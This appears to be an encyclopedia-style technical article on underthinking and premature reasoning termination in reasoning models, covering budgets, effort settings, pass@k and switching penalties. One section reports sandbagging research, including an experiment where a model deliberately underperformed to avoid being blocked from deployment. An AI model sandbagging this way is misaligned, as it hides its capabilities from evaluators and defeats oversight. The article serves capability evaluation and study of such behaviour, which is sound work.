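# Underthinking and premature reasoning termination in reasoning language models

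## How a reasoning model works through a problem and stops

Underthinking is the tendency of a reasoning language model to leave a promising approach to a problem before working it through. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) introduced the term. Premature reasoning termination is a related failure in which the model stops reasoning before it has a solution, even though it has room to continue. Both make it harder to measure what a model can do, because the resulting wrong answer may look exactly like one from a model that lacks the skill or fails on purpose.

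A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its final answer. The full text of a chain is called a trace, and a stretch of the trace that pursues a single approach is called a thought. OpenAI's o1 (2024) made reasoning models widely known. OpenAI's API does not show raw traces, so much of the research uses open-weight models whose full traces anyone can read, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3.

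### Writing the trace one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network assigns a number, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v}/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{t,v'}/T)}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the prompt and the trace so far, $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$, and $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

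This loop produces the trace and the answer as one sequence. *ESTAR* (2026), a paper on shortening traces, writes the sequence as an opening marker, some number of reasoning tokens, a closing marker, and then the answer. The closing marker is the end-of-thinking token. It has a logit like any other token, and the trace ends when the software samples it.

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, express this competition as a margin. Write $e$ for the end-of-thinking token and $y^*$ for the most probable other token:

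$$m_t = \log \frac{P(y^*)}{P(e)} = \frac{z_{t,y^*} - z_{t,e}}{T}$$

Suppose that at the end of a sentence the end-of-thinking token has probability 0.05 and the most likely continuation has probability 0.60. The margin between them is log 12, or about 2.5. Roughly one in twenty samples that reach this state will stop there. Two traces for the same problem can therefore differ a good deal in length by chance alone.

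Experimenters can also control when a model stops reasoning without changing its weights. Song and colleagues close the trace at a sentence boundary once the margin falls to a small threshold (0.1 for the Qwen3 models). They prove that, when the software always takes the most probable token, this amounts to adding a constant bonus to the logit of the end-of-thinking token. Blocking that token makes the model reason for longer. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) suppresses it and appends the word "Wait", which is one half of what papers call budget forcing.

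Nothing in the loop checks whether the problem is solved. The model has learned from training where traces tend to end, and it can learn to stop too early or too late. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that, on a non-trivial share of prompts, reasoned indefinitely without ever producing the end-of-thinking token. Without a cap on reasoning length, their benchmark scores were close to zero. The report tentatively attributes this to the smallest models having had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, since larger models in the same families stop much more reliably.

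### Budgets, effort settings and hard limits

A thinking budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may use in its trace. In Qwen3, software outside the model enforces this limit. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), when the trace reaches the length set by the user, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is short and the solution must be given now, along with the end-of-thinking token. The model then answers from whatever reasoning it has (a forced answer). Qwen's developers trained the model to respond both with and without thinking, and afterward it could answer from half-finished reasoning without having been trained to do so.

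*S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and video as well as text, uses budgets of this sort. It samples one trace per question and cuts it at different points, and the budget never appears in the model's input. Any difference in accuracy between two budgets therefore comes from the extra reasoning.

Stating a budget in the prompt has a much weaker effect. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to finish within 100 tokens of a given budget. Raising the stated budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened the average response by about 20%. Raising it from 2,000 to 32,000 added only 5%.

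Commercial thinking budgets have been looser than Qwen's. Google's developer guide *Gemini thinking* says that Gemini 2.5 models may go over or under the budget. Anthropic's 2025 *extended thinking* documentation describes the budget as a maximum that Claude might not reach, especially above 32,000 tokens. Anthropic has since deprecated the budget parameter for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and recommends an effort setting instead.

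An effort setting makes a model think more or less without fixing a number of tokens. In the version described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the operator puts a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message, and the model has been trained to write a shorter or longer trace accordingly. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% at low effort, 80.4% at medium and 95.8% at high, with the same weights and no tools. Effort still makes a difference to many recent models. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests models on the kind of data tasks large companies have, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3 at low effort and 51.8 at extra-high. Some other models scored lower at a higher setting, but by less than 2 points and within the margin of error. A low score at low effort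 is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot do a task.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* calls effort "soft guidance" and notes that the software writes the effort value into the prompt. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise describes the company's thinking levels as relative guidelines. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) points out that capping a trace changes only the number of thinking tokens, whereas raising the effort level also changes the prompt. If accuracy rises with effort, the cause may be the extra tokens or the different instruction. The paper therefore bases its claims about the amount of thinking on capped traces and on uncapped traces grouped by length, rather than on effort levels.

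The hard token limit is cruder than either. It covers both the reasoning and the answer, and the software stops generation when the limit is reached, even mid-sentence. OpenAI's documentation warns that a response may come back with the status "incomplete" before any visible answer exists, and recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when starting out. If an evaluator sets the limit too low and scores the empty response as wrong, the score reflects the limit rather than the model's ability to solve the problem.

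### Switching, stopping and being cut off

The possible failures are easier to tell apart in a small problem, such as counting the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. One approach starts with the 999 candidates, subtracts the 499 multiples of 2 and the 199 multiples of 5, then adds back the 99 multiples of 10, which were subtracted twice, to get 400. Current reasoning models find this easy, but the same things happen at greater length on hard problems.

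In premature switching, the model starts with the right approach and gets as far as 999 − 499 − 199, then writes "Alternatively" and begins to list numbers by hand. It drops the list for a half-remembered formula and ends up guessing. In premature termination, the model reaches 301, produces the end-of-thinking token, and answers 301 with thousands of tokens still available. In truncation, the model also reaches 301, but an outside limit cuts off the trace before the last step.

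A trace that the model ended itself and one that was cut off at the token limit can contain identical reasoning, and a saved transcript may not show which happened. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) treats a trace as truncated when it reaches the limit without a stop token. The experimenters then append the end-of-thinking token and prompt for a final answer, so someone reading only the text could mistake the inserted token for the model's own. Commercial interfaces do record the difference. Anthropic's, for example, returns "max_tokens" as the reason for stopping when the output reaches the limit.

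Premature switching usually makes a trace longer, because every new approach uses more tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested used on average 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones. This is a correlation, and hard problems produce both long traces and errors, but it is enough to show that underthinking traces aren't always short.

A short trace is not sufficient evidence of underthinking either. The counting problem takes only two lines to solve. A number divisible by neither 2 nor 5 must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so four in every ten qualify. Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. Song and colleagues took traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, forced an answer at every sentence boundary, and picked the best stopping point in hindsight. Accuracy rose by 8% on average, with 72% fewer thinking tokens. In one trace, the model correctly counted four distinct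 values but kept reasoning and answered 14. Trying every stopping point gives each trace many chances to be right, so a stopping rule without hindsight would gain less, but some of these traces clearly ran too long.

### Three explanations for one wrong answer

Suppose a model answers 301 to the counting problem. One explanation is inability, meaning failure that persists under reasonable changes of budget, prompt and sampling. In that case, the model cannot handle double counting, and it still does not reach 400 with ten times the budget, a reworded question or a hundred new samples. The changes must be reasonable because a prompt that spelled out the missing step would get the right answer from almost any model and would reveal little about what it can do unaided.

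Another explanation is non-strategic early stopping, in which a learned habit or a cue in the text leads the model to stop short of what it could do, without failing on purpose. The model can add back the multiples of 10, and does so in other samples. But its training may have rewarded brief traces on problems that look easy, making the end-of-thinking token very likely after "301".

The remaining explanation is sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's ability to serve some aim. An example would be if the model answered 301 when the prompt said that any model scoring above 50% in arithmetic would not be deployed, but 400 without that line. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on research into AI "scheming", describes a similar experiment in which a model was given the goal of advancing mathematical research and a notice that answering more than 50% of questions correctly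 would prevent its deployment. The model did worse with the notice than without it, and its trace included an explicit statement that it needed to underperform.

Definitions of sandbagging vary in breadth. *Lessons from a Chimp* also includes an experiment in which the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might give dangerous information. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines sandbagging more narrowly, as intentional underperformance during evaluation or alignment that obscures a model's true capabilities. A model that fails under orders fails deliberately, but the aim is the prompt writer's. Such a result therefore shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

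Each kind of event can have more than one explanation. A sandbagging model might end its trace early, wander between approaches, or write a long and careful trace with one planted error. Frequent switching can come from a model that never understood the problem or from one that dropped a good idea. It is more useful to distinguish failures by what affects them. Failures from habit should become less common when the model reasons for longer, and they should not depend on what failing would achieve, whereas sandbagging should.

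### Pass@1 and pass@k

The cheapest check on a single failure is to ask again. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. For one problem with pass@1 equal to $p$ and independent samples, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) proposed drawing $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing

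$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. If a model gives the correct answer, 400, in two of ten samples, the estimate for pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 67%, and the 2021 paper showed that this formula consistently underestimates pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the estimator assumes the samples are independent draws from the model and n is reasonably large relative to k.

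All k samples come from the same weights, prompt and limits. If even one contains a sound derivation of 400, the earlier answer of 301 did not come from a complete inability to solve the problem. In tests by Wang and colleagues, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 38.3% at pass@1 and 62.7% at pass@16 on the 2024 AIME. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, 16 tries with a 38.3% chance of success each would have brought pass@16 above 99.9%. The model therefore solved some problems in only some samples, and it typically failed all 16 attempts on more than a third of the set.

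A correct answer among several samples is weaker evidence of ability when a question has few possible answers, because the model may have guessed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so sixteen blind guesses would include the right one less than 2% of the time. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, has four options per question, so blind guessing would reach a pass@16 of 99%. A right answer on GPQA therefore counts as evidence of ability only if the reasoning behind it is sound.

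Resampling also often can't show why a model failed. If one sample out of sixteen is correct, the other fifteen may have failed because the model stopped early or because it made arithmetic errors. If all sixteen fail, the model may be unable to solve the problem, a token limit may have cut off every trace, or the model may be sandbagging consistently. To learn more, an experimenter has to change the conditions by holding the model to its first approach, keeping the trace open after the model has closed it, raising or lowering the token budget, or removing any reason the model might have to fail. The experimenter then needs to know which of these changes can distinguish between inability, non-strategic early stopping and sandbagging.

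## Measuring premature switching between approaches

Showing that a model underthinks requires finding where it switched approaches and judging whether the abandoned approach could have worked. The switches are fairly easy to find because models tend to mark them with words such as "Alternatively". Judging the abandoned approach is much harder, and the published measurements are weakest at this step.

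In January 2025, Wang and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure premature switching between approaches. The version later published at NeurIPS 2025 uses "long reasoning models" where the original title had "o1-like LLMs".

### Splitting a trace and judging its thoughts

The experiments covered two open-weight models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. Some of the tests also included a preview version of R1, but its web interface allowed only 50 messages a day. The problems came from MATH500 (500 high-school competition problems, graded from level 1 to 5), GPQA Diamond (the 198 highest-quality questions in GPQA) and the AIME contests of 2022 to 2024, which have 30 problems a year.

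To divide traces into thoughts, Wang and colleagues read responses from QwQ-32B-Preview and collected the phrases that accompanied a change of approach. They then used Llama-3.3-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, to find such phrases in every response and classify each one as a real change or only a habit of style. The real changes became the boundaries between thoughts.

A method like this misses switches that come without a stock phrase. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, describe a model that got stuck on a problem about regular polygons and moved from angles to coordinates with the words "Let me think about the coordinates". None of the nine phrases on their list of switch markers matches this wording. They therefore also look for places where the model's next-token probabilities are unusually spread out on both sides of a paragraph break.

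All the models in the 2025 study produced more thoughts as the MATH500 problems got harder, and the later experiments used only level 5. On the 2024 AIME, wrong responses were 225% longer than right ones and switched thoughts 418% more often. That is about 5.2 times the switches in about 3.3 times the text, so the switches also came closer together. Two conventional models, Qwen-Math-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers.

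To find out whether the models were dropping good ideas or never had any, Wang and colleagues had two smaller models judge every thought. DeepSeek had trained both judges on R1's outputs, building one on Llama and the other on Qwen. Each judge received the problem, the thought and the correct answer. Wang and colleagues instructed it to check the reasoning, to complete it if it could lead to the correct answer, and not to force an answer otherwise. The judge then rated its confidence out of 2. A thought counted as correct if at least one judge gave it a 2.

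By this standard, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. In more than half of the wrong responses, over a tenth of the thoughts were correct. Many of the correct thoughts came near the start, as we would expect if models find a workable approach early and then abandon it.

### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues turned these judgments into a score that measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought:

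$$\xi_{UT} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat{T}_i}{T_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of wrong responses, $T_i$ is the token length of the $i$-th wrong response, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first correct thought. If a response has no correct thought, $\hat{T}_i$ equals $T_i$ and the response adds nothing to the score. The reasoning is that the model never found a workable approach to abandon.

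The paper's main example is a problem with two equations that describe ellipses centred at (0, 0) and (20, 11). In its first thought, QwQ-32B-Preview identified the ellipses and set the two expressions equal, a valid start. It then went through 24 more thoughts and finished with a guess. The first thought ended at token 411 of 7,681, so the score for this response is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946.

The table gives the scores for whole test sets, multiplied by 100. A higher score means more underthinking.

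| Test set | Model | Accuracy (%) | Underthinking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 84.3 | 58.2 |
| MATH500, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 83.6 | 61.5 |
| MATH500, level 5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.5 | 65.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 59.6 | 48.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 46.7 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Preview | 46.7 | 75.7 |
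| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 37.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate model on every test set, but its underthinking score was the worst on MATH500 and GPQA and the best only on the AIME. Wang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may reason longer and less effectively when it is unsure, and that R1 may happen to suit AIME problems.

The AIME result may also be partly due to chance. R1's accuracy of 73.3% on 30 problems means 22 right answers, so its score of 37.0 is an average over eight wrong responses. Elsewhere the paper reports results from 32 responses per problem, using a weighted score that counts every right answer as zero. Dividing this score by the error rate, which the paper doesn't do, gives the average over wrong responses. That average is about 56 for R1 and 66 for QwQ-32B-Preview, so the gap between them shrinks from 28 points to 10. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B,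 which was less accurate than R1, it is about 51. In these figures, the score doesn't consistently rise or fall with accuracy, even on the AIME.

Scores are also hard to compare across models because each model's score covers only the problems it got wrong, and a stronger model fails on a harder set. R1 and QwQ fail on mostly different MATH500 problems, so a difference in their scores may come from the problems rather than the models.

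After the first correct thought, only the length of the remaining response affects the score. A model that leaves a good approach, returns to it and makes an error in the last line gets the same score as one that never returns, provided the lengths match. The model in the counting problem reached 301 by the right method but stopped before adding back the multiples of 10. Its only thought is a correct one, so $\hat{T}_i$ equals $T_i$ and the score is zero. Wang and colleagues regard "I give up" responses as a form of underthinking, but their score can't detect a model that quits during its first promising thought.

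### What the judges' errors could produce

The claim that most wrong responses contain a correct thought depends on how accurately the judges identify correct thoughts. Wang and colleagues tested the judges on the final thoughts of 90 AIME responses from QwQ-32B-Preview, counting a final thought as correct if the response was correct. This gave 35 correct thoughts and 55 incorrect ones, and both groups averaged about 278 tokens per thought. The judges classified 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect ones accurately.

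An error rate of 18.2% on incorrect thoughts sounds tolerable, but a long response gives the judges many chances to make that error. Suppose a wrong response contains ten thoughts, all of them hopeless. The probability that the judges pass at least one is

$$1 - 0.818^{10} \approx 0.87$$

This calculation is not from the paper. It assumes that the judges err independently on each thought and that their error rate is the same for earlier thoughts as for final ones. Under these assumptions, six hopeless thoughts would be enough to reach 70%.

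The thoughts' errors are probably not independent. The same two judges assess every thought in a response using the same problem and answer, so if they misjudge one thought they may well misjudge its neighbours. If their errors were perfectly shared within a response, the chance of at least one false "correct" would be only 18%, however many thoughts there were. The error rate is also uncertain because it is based on 55 test cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 30%, so with ten independent thoughts the chance of at least one false "correct" could be anywhere from 66% to 97%.

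False positives raise the underthinking score as well. If a response has $n$ hopeless thoughts of equal length, and the judges pass each one independently with probability $q$, the expected score is

$$1 - \frac{1-(1-q)^n}{nq}$$

With $q$ = 0.182, this is 0.52 for ten thoughts and 0.78 for twenty-five. The published scores run from 37 to 76 on the 100-point scale, so a model that never produced a good idea could score within this range, and would score worse the more it switched. A difference in score between two models may therefore reflect only a difference in how many thoughts they produce. The true error pattern is unknown, so this doesn't show that the real scores are artefacts.

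It is also doubtful that an error rate for final thoughts applies to early ones. A final thought usually ends in an answer, which the judges could compare with the correct answer they were given. An early thought may be a few lines that set up an approach. Almost any sensible opening is compatible with a correct solution, and a judge that is good at mathematics and knows the answer may supply most of the solution itself. In the ellipse problem, nearly all the difficulty comes after the first thought, so a judge's confidence that it could finish from there is poor evidence that QwQ-32B-Preview could have.

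The judges also missed 17.1% of the correct thoughts, which lowers the figures. Some of the flagged 70% surely do contain a correct thought, but the judgments alone don't show how many, or whether the model was able to solve those problems.

### Hard problems produce both switching and errors

Problem difficulty may explain both why wrong answers contain more switches and why they are longer. Besides the rise across MATH500 levels, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that reasoning models generate hypotheses more often as problems get harder and traces get longer.

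Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, dealt with this by comparing traces for the same question. They sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on 300 problems from American mathematics competitions and all of GPQA Diamond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, converted each trace into a graph of steps and marked the abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of steps marked this way.

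Feng and colleagues then subtracted each question's averages from the fraction of abandoned steps in each trace and from the trace's correctness, and correlated the differences. If a model solves a problem in 8 of 16 attempts, for example, this tests whether the 8 failures contain a larger fraction of abandoned steps than the 8 successes. Failed attempts did tend to contain a larger fraction, in all ten models and on both test sets. In mathematics, the association was clearest on the harder problems. Questions that a model always solved or always failed dropped out, since they have no mix of successes and failures to compare.

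Difficulty therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the failed-step fraction counts every abandoned attempt, including those the model was right to abandon. A model that misreads the problem at the start will reach more dead ends and is also more likely to give a wrong answer, even if it never abandons a good idea.

An editing experiment in the same paper suggests that failed branches could themselves lower accuracy. Feng and colleagues took 80 incorrect traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue it eight times. They then repeated this with the failed branch deleted. Deleting the first failed branch raised R1's accuracy from 20.9% to 29.4%, and deleting the last one raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, the same deletions raised accuracy from 28.1% to 36.4% and from 16.5% to 27.3%. Replacing the branch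 with a short summary also helped, though usually less than deleting it.

So a failed attempt that stays in the text makes later success less likely, even after the model has moved on. This mechanism differs from underthinking because the harm comes from the bad approach the model tried, and it can occur even if the model never dropped a promising one. The experiment also bears on whether the model was unable to solve these problems, because all these traces had ended in wrong answers, yet some continuations from the same starting point succeeded.

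Feng and colleagues also offer a selection test as causal evidence. From 64 responses per problem, they picked the one with the lowest failed-step fraction, which raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. But choosing among finished responses does not change how the model reasoned, so the test is better evidence that the fraction predicts errors than that it causes them.

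### Counting short thoughts

A rival measure avoids judging correctness altogether. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, count the thoughts in a trace that are shorter than some number of tokens $L$:

$$UF_L = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \lambda_i(L), \qquad \lambda_i(L) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |T_i| < L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$M$ is the number of thoughts and $|T_i|$ is now the length of the $i$-th thought. The result is the underthinking frequency. A capable language model such as DeepSeek-V3 splits the text into thoughts, after which computing the measure requires only token counts. Because the measure doesn't use an answer key or a judge of correctness, it avoids the false positives described above.

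Zhang and colleagues applied it to six reasoning models on the 2024 AIME and found short thoughts in all of them. QwQ-32B had the most. Among the four DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, had more than the three larger ones. With $L$ set to 100, short thoughts were more frequent on harder MATH-500 problems and in wrong answers. These comparisons also have the difficulty problem, because they do not hold the question fixed.

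Length is a weak proxy for premature abandonment because a thought can be short for good reasons. In the counting problem, a model might check whether zero belongs in the list, find that the problem specifies positive integers, and move on after 30 tokens. Any of the usual thresholds would count this as underthinking, even though the model settled the question. The same model might then spend 150 tokens on 999 − 499 − 199 and abandon the calculation one step from the answer, which is premature switching but does not count as such when $L$ is 100.

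The measurement also depends heavily on the threshold $L$. The paper illustrates underthinking with a DeepSeek-R1 response that has 74 thoughts of around 150 tokens each. A thought of that length falls below the threshold when $L$ is 200 but not when $L$ is 100. Models with a terse style, or with a tokenizer that packs more text into each token, will have more thoughts below any fixed threshold.

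The measure counts short thoughts instead of calculating their share of all thoughts, so longer traces have more chances to score badly. A trace with ten short thoughts gets the same score whether it has ten thoughts in total or a hundred. The ranking of models on this measure also doesn't match their accuracy. QwQ-32B had the most short thoughts but was the most accurate of the five models whose AIME 2024 results the paper lists, at 79.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had the most short thoughts in its family and scored 28.9%.

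When Zhang and colleagues intervene in a trace, they use a separate model to rate how promising each thought was, rather than relying on its length. In effect, they concede that brevity alone doesn't identify the thoughts worth saving.

### Stricter tests of whether an approach could have worked

Two papers from October 2026 replace the outside judge with firmer measures. Peng and colleagues test whether the model itself can finish a thought. They give it the question and a single thought, make it almost impossible for the model to produce words that tend to introduce a switch, and let it write until it reaches an answer. They count the thought as promising only if that answer is correct.

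This test has an advantage over asking a judge because it uses the model whose ability is in doubt. When Peng and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-8B, 1,051 sampled responses to olympiad-level problems contained 15,185 thoughts, about 14 each. Of these, 1,757 (11.6%) passed both the test and a further filter that removed overly long cases. For Qwen3-32B, 1,877 of 15,500 thoughts passed (12.1%), and the share across the four main models ranged from 11.6% to 13.8%. The paper also plots where the first correct thought appears for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME and for a small R1 distillation on MATH-500. It often appears early and is followed by many more switches.

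The test probably misses some viable thoughts. A model may fail only because it cannot use the suppressed words, which include "but", "now", "any", "other" and "check". DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a random sample of the rejected thoughts using the reference solution and judged about 8% to be potentially viable. The test can also count unviable thoughts as viable, because a model that can solve the problem from scratch may do so whatever thought it receives. The success rate would be easier to interpret if it were compared with the rate for completions that start from the question alone.

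These shares show how much a judge's errors can matter when good thoughts are uncommon. If judges with the accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured assessed 100 thoughts, 12 of them viable, they would pass about 10 of the viable thoughts and about 16 of the other 88. Most of the thoughts they called correct would therefore not be correct. The figures come from different models and problems, so this is only an illustration.

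In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used puzzles for which software can check exactly whether an abandoned approach was still viable. They tested Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic (grid puzzles of the "who lives in which house" kind), the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24) and PlanBench (planning a sequence of actions). A language model translated each step of Qwen3-8B's reasoning trace into a formal operation, with at least 89% accuracy on every task. A deterministic program then rebuilt the puzzle's state at each point and computed whether a correct solution was still reachable.

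This makes it possible to check whether switch words such as "Alternatively" reliably indicate underthinking. In half of the steps that these words flagged as underthinking, the model left a branch that could no longer lead to a correct solution, so it was right to switch. A count of such words therefore includes sound and premature switches in roughly equal numbers, at least on these puzzles.

Li and colleagues also measured how abandoning a viable branch relates to ending in a wrong answer. They compared traces of the same length on the same task, using odds ratios, where 1 means no association. The odds ratio for a wrong answer was 1.07 for traces that abandoned a viable hypothesis and 1.24 for those that dropped an achievable subgoal. Depending on the task, the model later returned to roughly 20% to 70% of the branches it had abandoned, and when it didn't, it often found another route.

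In the median case, the model spent 21% of its trace elsewhere before returning to an abandoned branch, and 47% before returning to an abandoned subgoal. Li and colleagues conclude that underthinking wastes tokens but contributes little to wrong answers. This seriously challenges the usual account, in which lost ideas are a main cause of failure.

The comparison may understate the harm, however. Abandoning a good branch makes a trace longer, and longer traces may fail more often. Comparing only traces of equal length leaves out any harm caused by the added length. The odds ratios also reflect only whether a trace contained an abandonment, so one brief detour counts as much as twenty.

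Exact viability doesn't measure how promising a branch is. A branch is viable if a solution exists somewhere below it, even if the model had no realistic chance of finding it. Four annotators who study language models confirmed only 32% of the steps that Li and colleagues flagged as underthinking, although they could see the chain of results leading to each step. They confirmed 27% of the steps flagged by switch words. So the annotators often didn't agree that leaving a viable branch was a mistake.

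Between a sixth and a third of the failing traces contained a complete and correct solution at some point. The model then kept searching or checking, and most of these traces ended in a different, wrong answer or ran out of budget. These failures are easier to interpret because the model had already solved the puzzle, which makes inability a poor explanation. But most traces that continued after a correct solution still ended correctly.

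### Newer models and closed models

Both papers date from October 2026, but they test older models, mainly from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Li and colleagues developed their translation step on Qwen3 traces and say that it would need new tuning and validation for another model family. Their method also requires problems with a finite search space, which excludes mathematical proof and most practical work.

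*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) covers a wider range of models, from seven families, but measures related behaviours. It finds self-correction in roughly 21% to 55% of responses from thinking models, against 3% to 15% for comparison models, and hypothesis testing in 22% to 52%, against 4% to 18%. Both behaviours involve changes of direction, but these figures do not measure whether the model left an approach that would have worked.

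The nearest evidence for closed models comes from 2025. Feng and colleagues compared answers to the same question and found more abandoned steps in the wrong ones across ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking and Grok 3 mini. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that success on programming tasks correlated with more reasoning steps in some models. The correlation was 0.22 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 0.79 for another model, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking showed only a weak relation on hard tasks. This is the reverse of the pattern on the AIME, but a step is a smaller unit than a thought, and many steps may belong to a single approach.

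No one has published a measurement of premature switching for the closed frontier models of 2026. Every method described here needs full traces, which outside researchers often cannot get for closed models. It is therefore unknown whether the newest systems still abandon good approaches as often as QwQ and R1 seemed to.

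## Tests that keep a model on its current approach

Wrong answers contain more switches between approaches than right ones, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the model may be abandoning good approaches or may never have had one. Holding the model to its current approach should correct some wrong answers if it is abandoning good approaches, but none if it never had one. An experimenter can therefore learn more by changing how readily a model switches than by counting its switches.

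Even when changes of strategy are correlated with lower accuracy, preventing them won't necessarily help, because a change can be a symptom of trouble the model is already having. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with reinforcement learning and used GPT-4o to look for changes of strategy in over a million traces. They found such changes in about 6.3% of traces, usually alongside lower accuracy. However, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 8.41 percentage points when they queried the model again with a cue to reconsider after it had been unsure of its next tokens. The second query also gave the model another chance at the problem, so the cue may not account for the whole gain.

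### A penalty on switching words

Wang and colleagues call their intervention the thought switching penalty, or TIP. For a while after each new thought begins, it lowers the logits of words that introduce a switch, such as "alternatively":

$$\hat{z}_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v} - \alpha & \text{if } v \in \hat{V} \text{ and } t < \Psi + \beta \\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{V}$ is the set of switching tokens and $\Psi$ is the position where the current thought began. The penalty has strength $\alpha$ and lasts for $\beta$ tokens. After that the model can switch without penalty, and the next thought starts a new window.

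The main experiments used $\alpha$ = 3 and $\beta$ = 600, with a sampling temperature of 0.7. If "Alternatively" would have had a 30% chance of coming next, the penalty lowers that chance to about 0.6%, assuming the software subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature, as is usual. The model can still switch approaches, but "Alternatively" needs a much higher score before the penalty to be as likely as it was.

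Wang and colleagues chose these values by testing QwQ-32B-Preview on the 60 problems of AIME 2022 and 2023. Accuracy across the 20 settings in their table ranged from 35.2% to 39.8%, and they chose the best one. With $\alpha$ fixed at 3, accuracy went from 35.2% to 39.3%, 38.5%, 39.8% and 37.1% as $\beta$ rose from 300 to 700 in steps of 100. This unevenness suggests that chance accounts for a percentage point or two of the differences. The table has no result without a penalty, so it does not show how much any setting helped on those problems.

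They then applied the same values to other test sets and models, with 32 responses per problem. In the table below, "failures removed" is the rise in accuracy divided by the original error rate, a calculation that isn't in the paper.

| Test set | Model | Pass@1 without TIP (%) | Pass@1 with TIP (%) | Failures removed | Switching tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3 | 44.1 | 9% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
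| AIME 2024 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4 | 64.1 | 7% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 4% | 13.8 → 5.7 |
| MATH500, level 5 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 83.1 | 83.7 | 4% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | QwQ-32B-Preview | 57.6 | 59.1 | 4% | 21.1 → 7.3 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but chance could explain some of the gains. Each AIME figure comes from 960 responses, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of up to about 2 points. R1's gain of 1.0 point could easily be due to chance, while QwQ's gain of 5.8 points probably isn't, at least on these 30 problems.

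QwQ's pass@16 on AIME 2024 also rose, from 62.7% to 74.0%, which is equivalent to solving more than three extra problems at least once in 16 attempts. The penalty adds no mathematical knowledge, so QwQ was already capable of solving some of the problems it had failed. R1's pass@16 stayed at 89.8%.

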